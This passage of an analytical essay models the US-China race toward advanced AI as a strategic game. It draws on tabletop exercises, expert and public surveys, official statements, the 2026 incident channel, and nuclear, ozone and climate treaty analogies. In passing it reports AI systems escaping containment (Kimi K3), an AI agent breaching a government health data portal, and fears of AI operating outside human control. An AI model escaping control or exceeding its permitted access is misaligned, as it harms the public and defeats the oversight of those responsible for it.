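Role-play leaves more choices to the players than experiments do. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI, held from September 2020 to July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, who formed four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. The players came from universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, mainly in Britain, the United States and other Western countries. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

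Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then choose two policy actions and decide how to spend their research capacity, in secret if they like. Research leads step by step to an AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A facilitator decides what each action achieves, often by rolling dice, and a final roll determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

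When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Only a few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one did not. Quite a few sessions ended with the trailing side attacking the leader to stop it from finishing. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. Players sometimes paused before reaching the most advanced AI, and these sessions often ended better.

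These are impressions rather than counts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Three of them designed the game and ran the sessions they reported on, which they acknowledge may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

The rules also made a race likely. The designers wanted to simulate one to make players aware of catastrophic risks. They gave each team its own victory conditions and let companies get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early. They also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, although real progress later proved closer to the game than to their forecasts. Sessions lasted about four and a half hours on average, and cooperation should unravel towards the end, as in a repeated game with a known last round.

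Players' behavior is more informative where the rules left them a choice. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew about the dangers and had argued for safety earlier in the session. That is striking, but players suffer no real harm from a fictional catastrophe, and a team that waits may see another team win.

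The losing side's attacks led the designers to conclude, much as Patell and Guest did, that a good outcome often requires an advance agreement that whoever develops the most advanced AI will respect the autonomy of other states. The designers could not say how to enforce such a promise.

### Officials in simulated crises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises involve people closer to power. The players act as senior American officials at a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which has to recommend a response to an AI crisis. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year. Each run lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run.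 The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

Some of the later exercises involved more senior people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with a total of 119 participants, including senior government officials. They responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals who used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

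These exercises can't show how often races or pacts emerge, because all the players are on the same side. The scenario determines what foreign governments have done, so there is no opposing player to accept an offer, refuse it or cheat. Two of the scenarios, the pandemic and the European cyberattacks, are also about accidents and misuse rather than a contest between states.

The exercises are better evidence of what officials would want in a crisis. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players stressed the need to prepare, with faster ways to analyse AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. A country can do all this without its rival's agreement, so officials could want it in any of the six games. But players were asked for an American response to an emergency, which also favours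 such answers.

### From players to governments

A person deciding alone within two minutes for a £2 prize is a poor substitute for a government. Governments have advisers, intelligence agencies and months to think. They can write penalties into a treaty, and they will have to deal with each other again. They also have much more to lose, which could make them more careful about a shared danger or more afraid of coming second.

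The percentages from these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often states would race. Differences between treatments are more likely to carry over, especially when they are large and theory predicted them. By that standard, the effect of an unknown threshold is the strongest result here. It follows from the incentives rather than from anything peculiar to students, and governments might respond to those incentives even more strongly if they calculate more carefully than students do.

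Experiments of this kind cannot show which game governments are in, because the researchers choose the payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg could move their students from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma by changing one rule. How Washington and Beijing rank the possible outcomes is disputed.

In role-play, the ranking of outcomes comes from the players, who act on their own ideas of what leaders want. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that their mostly Western players were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments and companies, and that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The way a team in Cambridge plays the Chinese government is therefore evidence of what people in Cambridge believe about it. Such beliefs can still matter if the players are officials, since in a stag hunt a state that wrongly expects its rival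 to cheat will race.

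## How governments rank the outcomes: surveys, statements and conduct

The simplest way to find out how leaders rank the four outcomes is to ask them. The psychologist Scott Plous tried something close to this during the Cold War. Most game theorists at the time modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but Plous doubted that either side had the preferences that define that game.

### Plous's perceptual dilemma

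Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed the US Senate and used "surrogate" Soviet political elites to stand in for the real ones. He also reviewed both countries' political declarations. He concluded that each side's first choice was mutual disarmament, but that each wrongly believed the other's first choice was to arm alone.

Plous called this a perceptual dilemma and, in *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), gave it three conditions. Both sides prefer mutual arms reductions to every other outcome, both consider disarming while the other arms the worst outcome, and each thinks the other would most like to arm alone. In the letters of the basic game, both states rank R first and S last, as in a stag hunt, but each believes that its rival ranks T first, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

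With the stag hunt payoffs used for treaties (10 for mutual restraint, 7 for racing alone, 3 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone), the trust threshold is 50 percent. If each government is 80 percent sure that the other would rather race alone, it can be at most 20 percent confident that the other will show restraint. That is below the threshold, so both race. Each gets 3, although both preferred mutual restraint and would have kept to it without penalties.

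Plous suggested that one side could break the deadlock caused by suspicion with a clear, time-limited series of disarmament initiatives. In this example, a state that holds back for one round against a racing rival lowers its payoff by 3. If that convinces the rival, each later round of mutual restraint pays 7 more than mutual racing. If it doesn't, the time limit keeps the loss small. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) tested the idea in an experiment. A strategy of sticking to the status quo kept people competitive in both the perceptual dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma. Disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by exploiting a generous rival.

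The experiment is more convincing than the evidence about real leaders. A senator who tells a researcher he wants both sides to disarm may only be giving the respectable answer, and stand-ins for Soviet politicians may not think like them. Plous's 1993 survey asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what Soviet and American leaders wanted, so it measured outsiders' opinions of the superpowers. Outsiders also disagreed with one another. In another survey, Australian parliamentarians, business people, soldiers and peace activists described a prisoner's dilemma more often than a perceptual one. Plous himself accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma through much of the Cold War.

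His question would work for AI with few changes. Officials in Washington and Beijing could score the four outcomes for their own country and then for the other. The AI surveys described below are relevant to parts of that payoff table, mainly how much people value leading and how much danger they would accept to lead.

### American security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of 111 practitioners and experts, conducted between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Two of the co-authors were from the Forecasting Research Institute. Of the respondents, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and more than 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

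The survey respondents took the danger of AI seriously. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, according to the report of the survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). They agreed little on the figure, with the middle half of the answers running from 15 to 75 percent. One in four saw at least a 10 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a global catastrophe, which the survey described as at least 10 million deaths.

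The result closest to a ranking is that 61 percent of the respondents who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. This is evidence against deadlock, at least among these practitioners. Someone who thinks a lead isn't worth the risk has little reason to prefer an open race to a joint slowdown, provided the slowdown reduces the risk.

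The survey result is weaker evidence for a stag hunt, because whether the game is one depends on how much danger racing adds. Suppose a practitioner would accept a 5 percent risk for American leadership and thinks the actual risk is 8 percent. She is one of the 61 percent. If she also thinks that careful development would carry a 7 percent risk, racing adds only one percentage point, and she may think a lone lead is well worth that. Her answer also doesn't tell us what she would advise if China raced. In the RAND model, a state that holds back while its rival races still suffers the full harm of a catastrophe, so she could think the danger unacceptable and still advise Washington to race.

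The same respondents' most common concern was adversaries' misuse of AI, which 72 percent placed among the top three threats. They specifically feared that adversaries' AI could erode America's technological superiority, and 54 percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. They seem to have feared both catastrophe, which makes the game more like a stag hunt, and falling behind, which makes it more like a prisoner's dilemma.

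IST's leaders wrote in the foreword that the experts' preferred balance between speed and safety already tilted toward caution. Officials in general may not share that preference, because IST chose people with relevant experience instead of drawing a random sample, and it had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. But the survey closed before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the lead author's reminder that a lot had happened since, so the same people might be more worried now.

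### The American public

Members of the public are further from the decision, and pollsters have mostly asked them about leadership. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) draws on a survey of 3,488 adults in the last week of June 2026. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not at all important. The share giving one of the top two answers rose with age, from 26 percent of people under 30 to 56 percent of those 65 and older, and was higher among Republicans (54 percent) than Democrats (34 percent).

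In an earlier survey, reported in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in developing and using AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Some 37 percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or more. The 72 percent looks more hawkish than Pew's 43 percent, probably in large part because the surveys used different scales. Adding Pew's "somewhat important" group raises its total to 77 percent.

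Neither question distinguishes between the games. Leadership is important if coming first is better than coming second, which is true throughout the RAND model, including in its stag hunt. A person could rate American leadership 10 out of 10 for importance and still want both countries to slow down.

RAND also asked how worried people would be if China led the world in AI, and 72 percent again answered 6 or more. People who knew more about AI applications placed more importance on American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that many Americans want leadership for the technology's opportunities, and that they fear a Chinese lead because of the general rivalry with China. If so, the United States might still get some of those opportunities if it came second, but Americans would fear a Chinese lead even if AI turned out to be worth less than expected.

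Pew found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was and a third weren't sure. According to Mazarr, American officials assume the United States is ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' contest model, the laggard has more reason to race than the leader, even when both fear catastrophe equally. Voters who think the United States is behind could therefore want different policies from officials who have the same values but think it is ahead.

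These surveys are all about American opinion. For Beijing's ranking, and for Washington's official one, the evidence is what the governments say and do.

### Washington's position

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by RAND, the US administration wants to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This goal implies a large gap between coming first and coming second, but it tells us less about how the United States would behave if China held back. It is therefore consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, with chicken, or with a stag hunt if the danger is larger than that gap. Taken literally, it describes a state that cares only about its lead, and two such states would be in deadlock.

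President Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 looks like better evidence, because he was answering an actual proposal. He gave the US lead over China as his reason. Around his summit with Xi Jinping later that month, he again cited American leadership to explain why he was reluctant to add guardrails. That would be a good reason not to slow down alone in any game where restraining alone is the worst outcome, but it would justify refusing a joint slowdown only if he expects to win an open race or thinks the danger is small. Amodei's proposal included both slowing down alone and slowing down jointly, so we can't tell which part Trump was rejecting.

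He opposed new rules that might slow development but said that the authorities could step in if necessary, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), an Arabic-language news report. He may therefore be willing to accept some loss of speed in an emergency.

American policy on chips is harder to reconcile with the idea that any Chinese gain would be disastrous. The United States restricts sales of its best chips, which slows China without slowing American companies. A government could want that in any game where a lead is valuable, including a stag hunt in which it doesn't trust its rival. But Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee. If coming second were worth −30 instead of 2 in the RAND model, each percentage point of a state's chance of being first would be worth five times as much, and the fee would have to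 be far larger to make up for losing one. So either the administration doesn't think second place would be that bad, or it thinks H200s hardly change the odds. It might also value China's dependence on American technology, as Babic and Wong do.

### Beijing's position

Chinese officials talk more about control than American officials do. Arab48 contrasts Trump's opposition to new limits with China's insistence that advanced systems stay under human supervision, but the difference is smaller than this suggests. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said he wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". A government can say this in any of the six games, because an AI that escapes control is no use to the state that built it.

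In the statements discussed here, Beijing never offers to slow down if the United States does. Chinese regulations do constrain developers, but the requirement to uphold core socialist values protects the Communist Party's control over information. That requirement doesn't show how the party weighs a lead in AI against the danger of losing control of a superintelligence.

China's government is also investing in data and computing power, and its earlier efforts have shown results. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. But fast growth counts as racing here only if safeguards suffer. China would want more computing power whether it hoped to pull ahead or wanted mutual restraint but doubted it would happen.

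Some conduct is hidden and therefore hard to compare with official statements. In July 2026, The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde reported a previously undisclosed military partnership between China and Russia. As part of it, according to a summary by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Russia reportedly traded combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence says that a Russian drone has already benefited. If the reports are accurate, Beijing wants a military advantage from AI now. But drones are a long way from superintelligence, and a state might race to develop one while holding back on the other.

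China may have its own reasons to fear accidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite a Wired report from August that Kimi K3, one of China's most powerful models, had escaped containment. An accident at home is likely to influence Chinese leaders more than a warning from a foreign company that also wants them to slow down.

### Why statements reveal so little

The table compares the main items with the games over the pace of AI. It leaves out coordination with distributional conflict, which is about whose rules prevail.

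| Evidence | Games it fits | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The Action Plan's goal of dominance | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken, or a stag hunt with an even greater danger | A small prize |
| Trump's refusal to slow down | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, chicken, or a stag hunt with little trust | Harmony |
| Chip controls, with some sales for a fee | All five | A belief that any help to China is ruinous |
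| Practitioners' view that the risk is too high for the prize | All except deadlock | Deadlock, among practitioners |
| Chinese calls for human control | All five | Nothing |
| China's investment in computing power | All five | Nothing, unless safeguards suffer |

China's calls for human control should hardly change our estimate of which game it is in. Suppose we think a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma are equally likely, and that China would call for human control 95 percent of the time if it were in a stag hunt and 85 percent of the time if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Such a call should then raise our estimate of the probability of a stag hunt from 50 percent to only 53 percent.

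Domestic audiences add to the problem. A Republican president whose voters mostly think leading in AI is very important has reason to promise victory, whatever he would accept from Beijing in private. China's leaders can't easily tell their public that they would settle for second place, either. IST's survey also shows a difference between private and public views. Of the 42 experts who completed its cybersecurity section, 93 percent favoured mandatory regulation, but the institute says the consensus in its anonymous results has not led to broad public calls for such rules.

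Even so, the two countries could be in something like Plous's perceptual dilemma. David Sacks says that Washington can't trust Beijing or verify what it does, and Beijing suspects that an American appeal for restraint is a trick. Each would probably expect the other to exploit a pause. But that dilemma also requires both sides to prefer mutual restraint to a lone lead. Many American practitioners may have that preference, but the president they advise says he wants to win. If Trump means it, China is right to suspect the United States and would lose ground by trusting it more.

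### The September summit and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Washington during a Chinese state visit from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published a fact sheet late on the last night with two results on AI. The first was a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, due to meet next by November. The second was a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", which some people compared to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

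The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement of 26 September instead used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the new term, which falls short of adopting it. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The names are limited evidence, but they show that the governments could announce a joint result without agreeing on how to describe it. A treaty that limited "superintelligence" would need a much more exact definition than either side has had to give so far.

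Bessent had focused on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before. Arab48 reports that the risks discussed included AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The fact sheet did not specify which agencies would run the channel, what kinds of incident it would cover, or how it would operate.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger for the channel. Such break-ins have become a practical concern after the Hugging Face attack and Australia's report that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected that it would take something more serious, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.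 His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Both governments would gain from such a channel even if neither ever slowed down. Suppose that an AI accident crosses the border in 10 percent of years if both restrain, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both do. Suppose also that half of these accidents lead to retaliation without a channel, but only a tenth do with one, and that retaliation lowers each side's payoff by 20. The channel then raises each state's expected payoff by 0.8 a year if both restrain, 1.6 if one races and 2.4 if both do. Because it improves every outcome, two states would want it whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or deadlock over the speed of AI. An agreement on the channel therefore doesn't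 show which of these games they are in. It rules out only deadlock over the channel itself, which could happen if one side feared that reporting an accident would reveal too much.

In this example the channel helps racing states more than restrained ones, because racing states have more accidents. If the payoffs in the stag hunt above are yearly, adding these gains raises the trust threshold from 50 to 63 percent. A safer race can therefore be slightly harder to stop. This is no reason to do without a channel, since both states are better off with one in every case.

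The summit is evidence against the most extreme reading of the Action Plan, in which the United States cares only about its lead. A state like that would see no benefit in avoiding an accident that hurt both sides equally, but Washington evidently does. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

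The dialogue's agenda expanded slightly in the autumn. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the next meeting between Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue. They were to meet in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences.

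Sharing test methods goes further than a hotline because it could make the models themselves safer. But it doesn't require either country to delay a model that fails a test, and even a state that intends to race would want to know which of its models are dangerous. The exchange would reveal more about their intentions if each side let the other watch its tests.

On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

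Those details could provide better evidence than the announcement did. Triolo points out that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The reporting rules would also help each government find out what its companies are doing, which Sytsma and Moon treat as the first step toward a believable pact. The first real alert would be a harder test, especially if it concerned a secret project. Reporting such an accident promptly would reveal work the government had wanted to hide, so a government racing in secret would be tempted to say nothing.

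## Nuclear, ozone and climate cooperation as games

The United States and China have not yet made promises to each other about how fast they will develop AI. Governments have made and broken such promises about nuclear weapons, ozone-destroying chemicals and greenhouse gases, and scholars have used the same games to explain what happened.

### Nuclear weapons

Scholars usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, and arms control as cooperation in the repeated game. Crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962 looked more like the game of chicken. If Plous was right about the perceptual dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong model of the arms race for at least part of the Cold War.

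In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) allowed that different arms races could be different games. They took examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war, and asked how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation could slow a race under different patterns of preferences. They also took into account four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control.

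The superpowers tried something like a tacit bargain in 1958, when they and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

Moscow refused to admit inspectors, so the missile agreements of the 1970s limited things that each side could count without them. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in dock, so the 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers, at roughly 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet ones on land. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

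Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their warhead totals rose while their launchers stayed within the limits. The next agreement, in 1979, partly closed this gap by counting every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads if either side had ever tested that type with several. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, though both governments broadly kept to it for some years.

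The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced on-site inspection. Inspectors could check warehouses for missiles that satellites could not see, and each side kept a team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. New START, which took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, let inspectors choose a missile and count the warheads on it.

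Most of this structure is now gone. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear states. It left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019, five years after publicly accusing Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Russia suspended New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026, at the end of its only permitted extension.

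Weak inspection is a poor explanation for why these treaties ended. Washington left the first openly because its preferences had changed. It found what it considered a breach of the second but could not get Russia to stop. With better detection, a state learns sooner that mutual restraint has ended, but it still needs a way to restore it.

Countries could get around a cap on AI chips by improving their algorithms, just as they got around the 1972 freeze by adding warheads. As a partial remedy, a treaty could borrow from the 1979 counting rule and count every large data centre at the most dangerous use its hardware allows, whatever its owner says it is doing. Countries would give up much more under this rule than they did with missiles, because scrapping a missile takes away nothing the economy needs, while idling a data centre means losing medical research, software and revenue.

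Hidden cheating also mattered less in the nuclear case. A hundred secret warheads would have added about 6 percent to a force of 1,550 and would not have let either side escape retaliation, so both could stop at rough parity despite some doubt about the other's arsenal. If AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage, one hidden project could matter more than everything the inspectors had counted. Six months' notice of withdrawal, which was tolerable in 2001, might then be enough time to decide the race.

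The nuclear comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A missile in its silo mainly endangers other countries, and its owner benefits by threatening to use it. An AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it, even before any country had used it as a threat. This risk makes racing less attractive and the game more like a stag hunt.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, although the problem looks like one with many players, since every country used the gases and all shared the damage. He cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate from the time of the Montreal Protocol negotiations,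 which he takes from Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*.

| Outcome for the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 0 |
| The United States alone makes the treaty's cuts | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties make them | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The agency projected more than five million American deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut.

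In the notation of the basic game, the American payoffs in billions of dollars are 0 for P, 1,352 for S and 3,554 for R. S is above P, which rules out both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The table doesn't give T, the payoff from doing nothing while everyone else cuts, but free riding would have saved the United States only $21 billion. T would be above R only if, with other countries already cutting, American cuts added less than $21 billion to American benefits, or under 0.6 percent of the total. The game was therefore probably harmony for the United States.

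The figures are open to doubt because they add up deaths over nearly two centuries, but Sunstein argues that the government believed something like them. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion and settled a dispute inside the Reagan administration. American conduct is also consistent with that conclusion, since the country had banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

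The United States gained by acting alone, but it also wanted a treaty because its share of the problem was shrinking. Without controls, ozone loss was projected to reach 50 percent by 2100. American cuts alone would have reduced that to 49 percent, while the treaty would have reduced it to 1.2 percent. Other governments were less eager. Britain had a large CFC producer to protect, and the European Community wanted no more than a freeze. Developing countries saw little reason to pay for damage that richer ones had caused.

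The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a compromise between the American proposal for a 95 percent cut in CFCs and the European proposal for a freeze. It required countries to halve CFCs by 1998, with a ten-year delay for developing countries. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out several CFCs, and rich countries began to pay poorer countries' costs through a fund. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty. By the time Sunstein wrote, global emissions had fallen by more than 95 percent.

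#### How a trade ban changes the game

The treaty also banned members from trading the controlled chemicals, and products containing them, with non-members. Barrett (1999) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that under such a ban, cutting pollution can still be a prisoner's dilemma, but joining the treaty becomes a coordination game, in which each country prefers to join if enough others do.

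Suppose that ten similar countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of 5, and that each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. A country that cuts spends 5 and gains 1 from its own cut, so none does, although each would gain 5 overall if they all did. Now suppose that treaty members stop trading with outsiders, and that each lost trading partner lowers a country's payoff by 1.

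| Other countries already in the treaty | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | Stay out |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | Stay out |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | Stay out |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | Join |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | Join |

A country that joins loses a net 4 on its own cut and gives up trade with the countries still outside. Once seven countries have joined, the remaining three follow. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes the same tipping point in the refrigerant market, which shrank for outsiders with each new member.

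A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders might not believe the threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that Montreal's threat, which the parties never had to carry out, was credible because a ban would stop leakage. Without a ban, factories would move to non-member countries if only members cut production.

This makes the ban's effect hard to measure, because countries that wanted to cut anyway would have behaved the same way. Sunstein notes that many cut earlier and further than the treaty required. Russia's case is better evidence, because it threatened not to comply and the other parties responded by hinting at trade restrictions. According to Barrett, the hint led Russia to comply.

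#### Chips, cloud access and markets

Members of an AI pact could deny outsiders advanced chips, rented computing power, and customers for their models. Chips are the closest match to CFCs, because so few firms can make them. The argument about leakage also applies. If members slowed their own AI development but kept selling chips to everyone else, development would move elsewhere, so they would have their own reason to stop the sales.

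The third measure would face a problem that Montreal's negotiators also faced. They intended to restrict goods made with CFCs as well as goods containing them, but experts concluded that restricting goods merely made with CFCs was impracticable. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't tell whether a circuit board was washed in them. Similarly, members of an AI pact could block a foreign chatbot, but they could hardly identify every program or drug that a foreign model had helped to design.

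Such a ban could work on middle-sized countries that depend on imported chips and foreign customers. It would be much harder to use against a rival great power. In the ten-country example, if China and four countries that mainly trade with it stayed outside, there would be five members. China would then lose 8 by joining and 5 by staying out, so it would join only if its partners did too.

The stakes are also higher. With the common payoffs and c = 1, a state gains 1.4 by racing alone, so a trade loss of 1.5 would deter it. If coming second is worth −30, the state gains 11 by racing alone, and few trade penalties are that large.

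Montreal's ban worked as a threat that nobody carried out, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it is too late for China to avoid the controls by joining a pact. The United States could still offer to lift them as a reward for joining and showing restraint. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game. The two governments would therefore still need to coordinate on such a pact.

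Montreal was also helped by the prospect of substitutes for the controlled chemicals, which didn't depend on the treaty's design. American chemical companies opposed controls until about 1986, when they made progress on substitutes and saw a market for them. AGI has no obvious substitute, unless developers can sell narrower or better-controlled systems that do most of what customers want. When the chemical companies changed their position, European officials speculated that they had secretly developed substitutes and wanted the treaty for commercial reasons. Chinese officials now dismiss American AI companies' calls for restraint with similar suspicion. The Europeans may have been partly right about the motive, but the treaty was still good for Europe.

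### The climate

Climate change looks much more like a free-riding dilemma. Every country benefits from emissions cuts made anywhere but pays for its own. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked what treaties could achieve when no outside authority can enforce them. He assumed that a treaty lasts only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

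The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reproduces an example that it credits to Barrett. Ten identical countries share the atmosphere. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 10 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/8. Countries outside a treaty consider only their own benefit and cut 40 units each. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, so each member cuts more as more countries join.

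| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A treaty among all ten countries would be best for everyone, but a country that left it would get 32,600 instead of 20,000. A member would also gain by leaving any smaller treaty of four or more countries. In a four-country treaty, for example, each member gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 if it left and the other three continued. A three-country treaty holds because a member gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, but it achieves only 12 percent of the possible gain.

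The alternative is a treaty that requires smaller cuts from more countries. If all ten cut 80 units each, each gets 7,200, and the total of 72,000 is more than the three-country treaty can produce. A country that went back to cutting 40 while the others kept cutting 80 would gain only 200. The other nine could cancel that gain by easing their own cuts slightly, which would lower each one's payoff by about 156. To cancel the gain from abandoning a treaty with cuts of 400, each of them would have to accept a loss of 2,250. A threat that would hurt the punishers that much is less credible, so it is harder to keep countries in a treaty with deep cuts.

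VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes Barrett's prediction as a choice between broad but shallow treaties and deep but narrow ones. In later work on consensus treaties, Barrett explained when and why broad but shallow treaties may be better.

A treaty can sometimes have both many members and deep commitments. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between the two depends on requiring every member to adopt the same policy, and disappears for many problems if members' obligations can differ. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, finds that a treaty can also attract more than three members when countries invest in green technology and choose how long the treaty lasts. If few countries join, the members may agree only to a short treaty, which discourages everyone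 from investing. That prospect makes staying out less attractive.

#### From Kyoto to Paris

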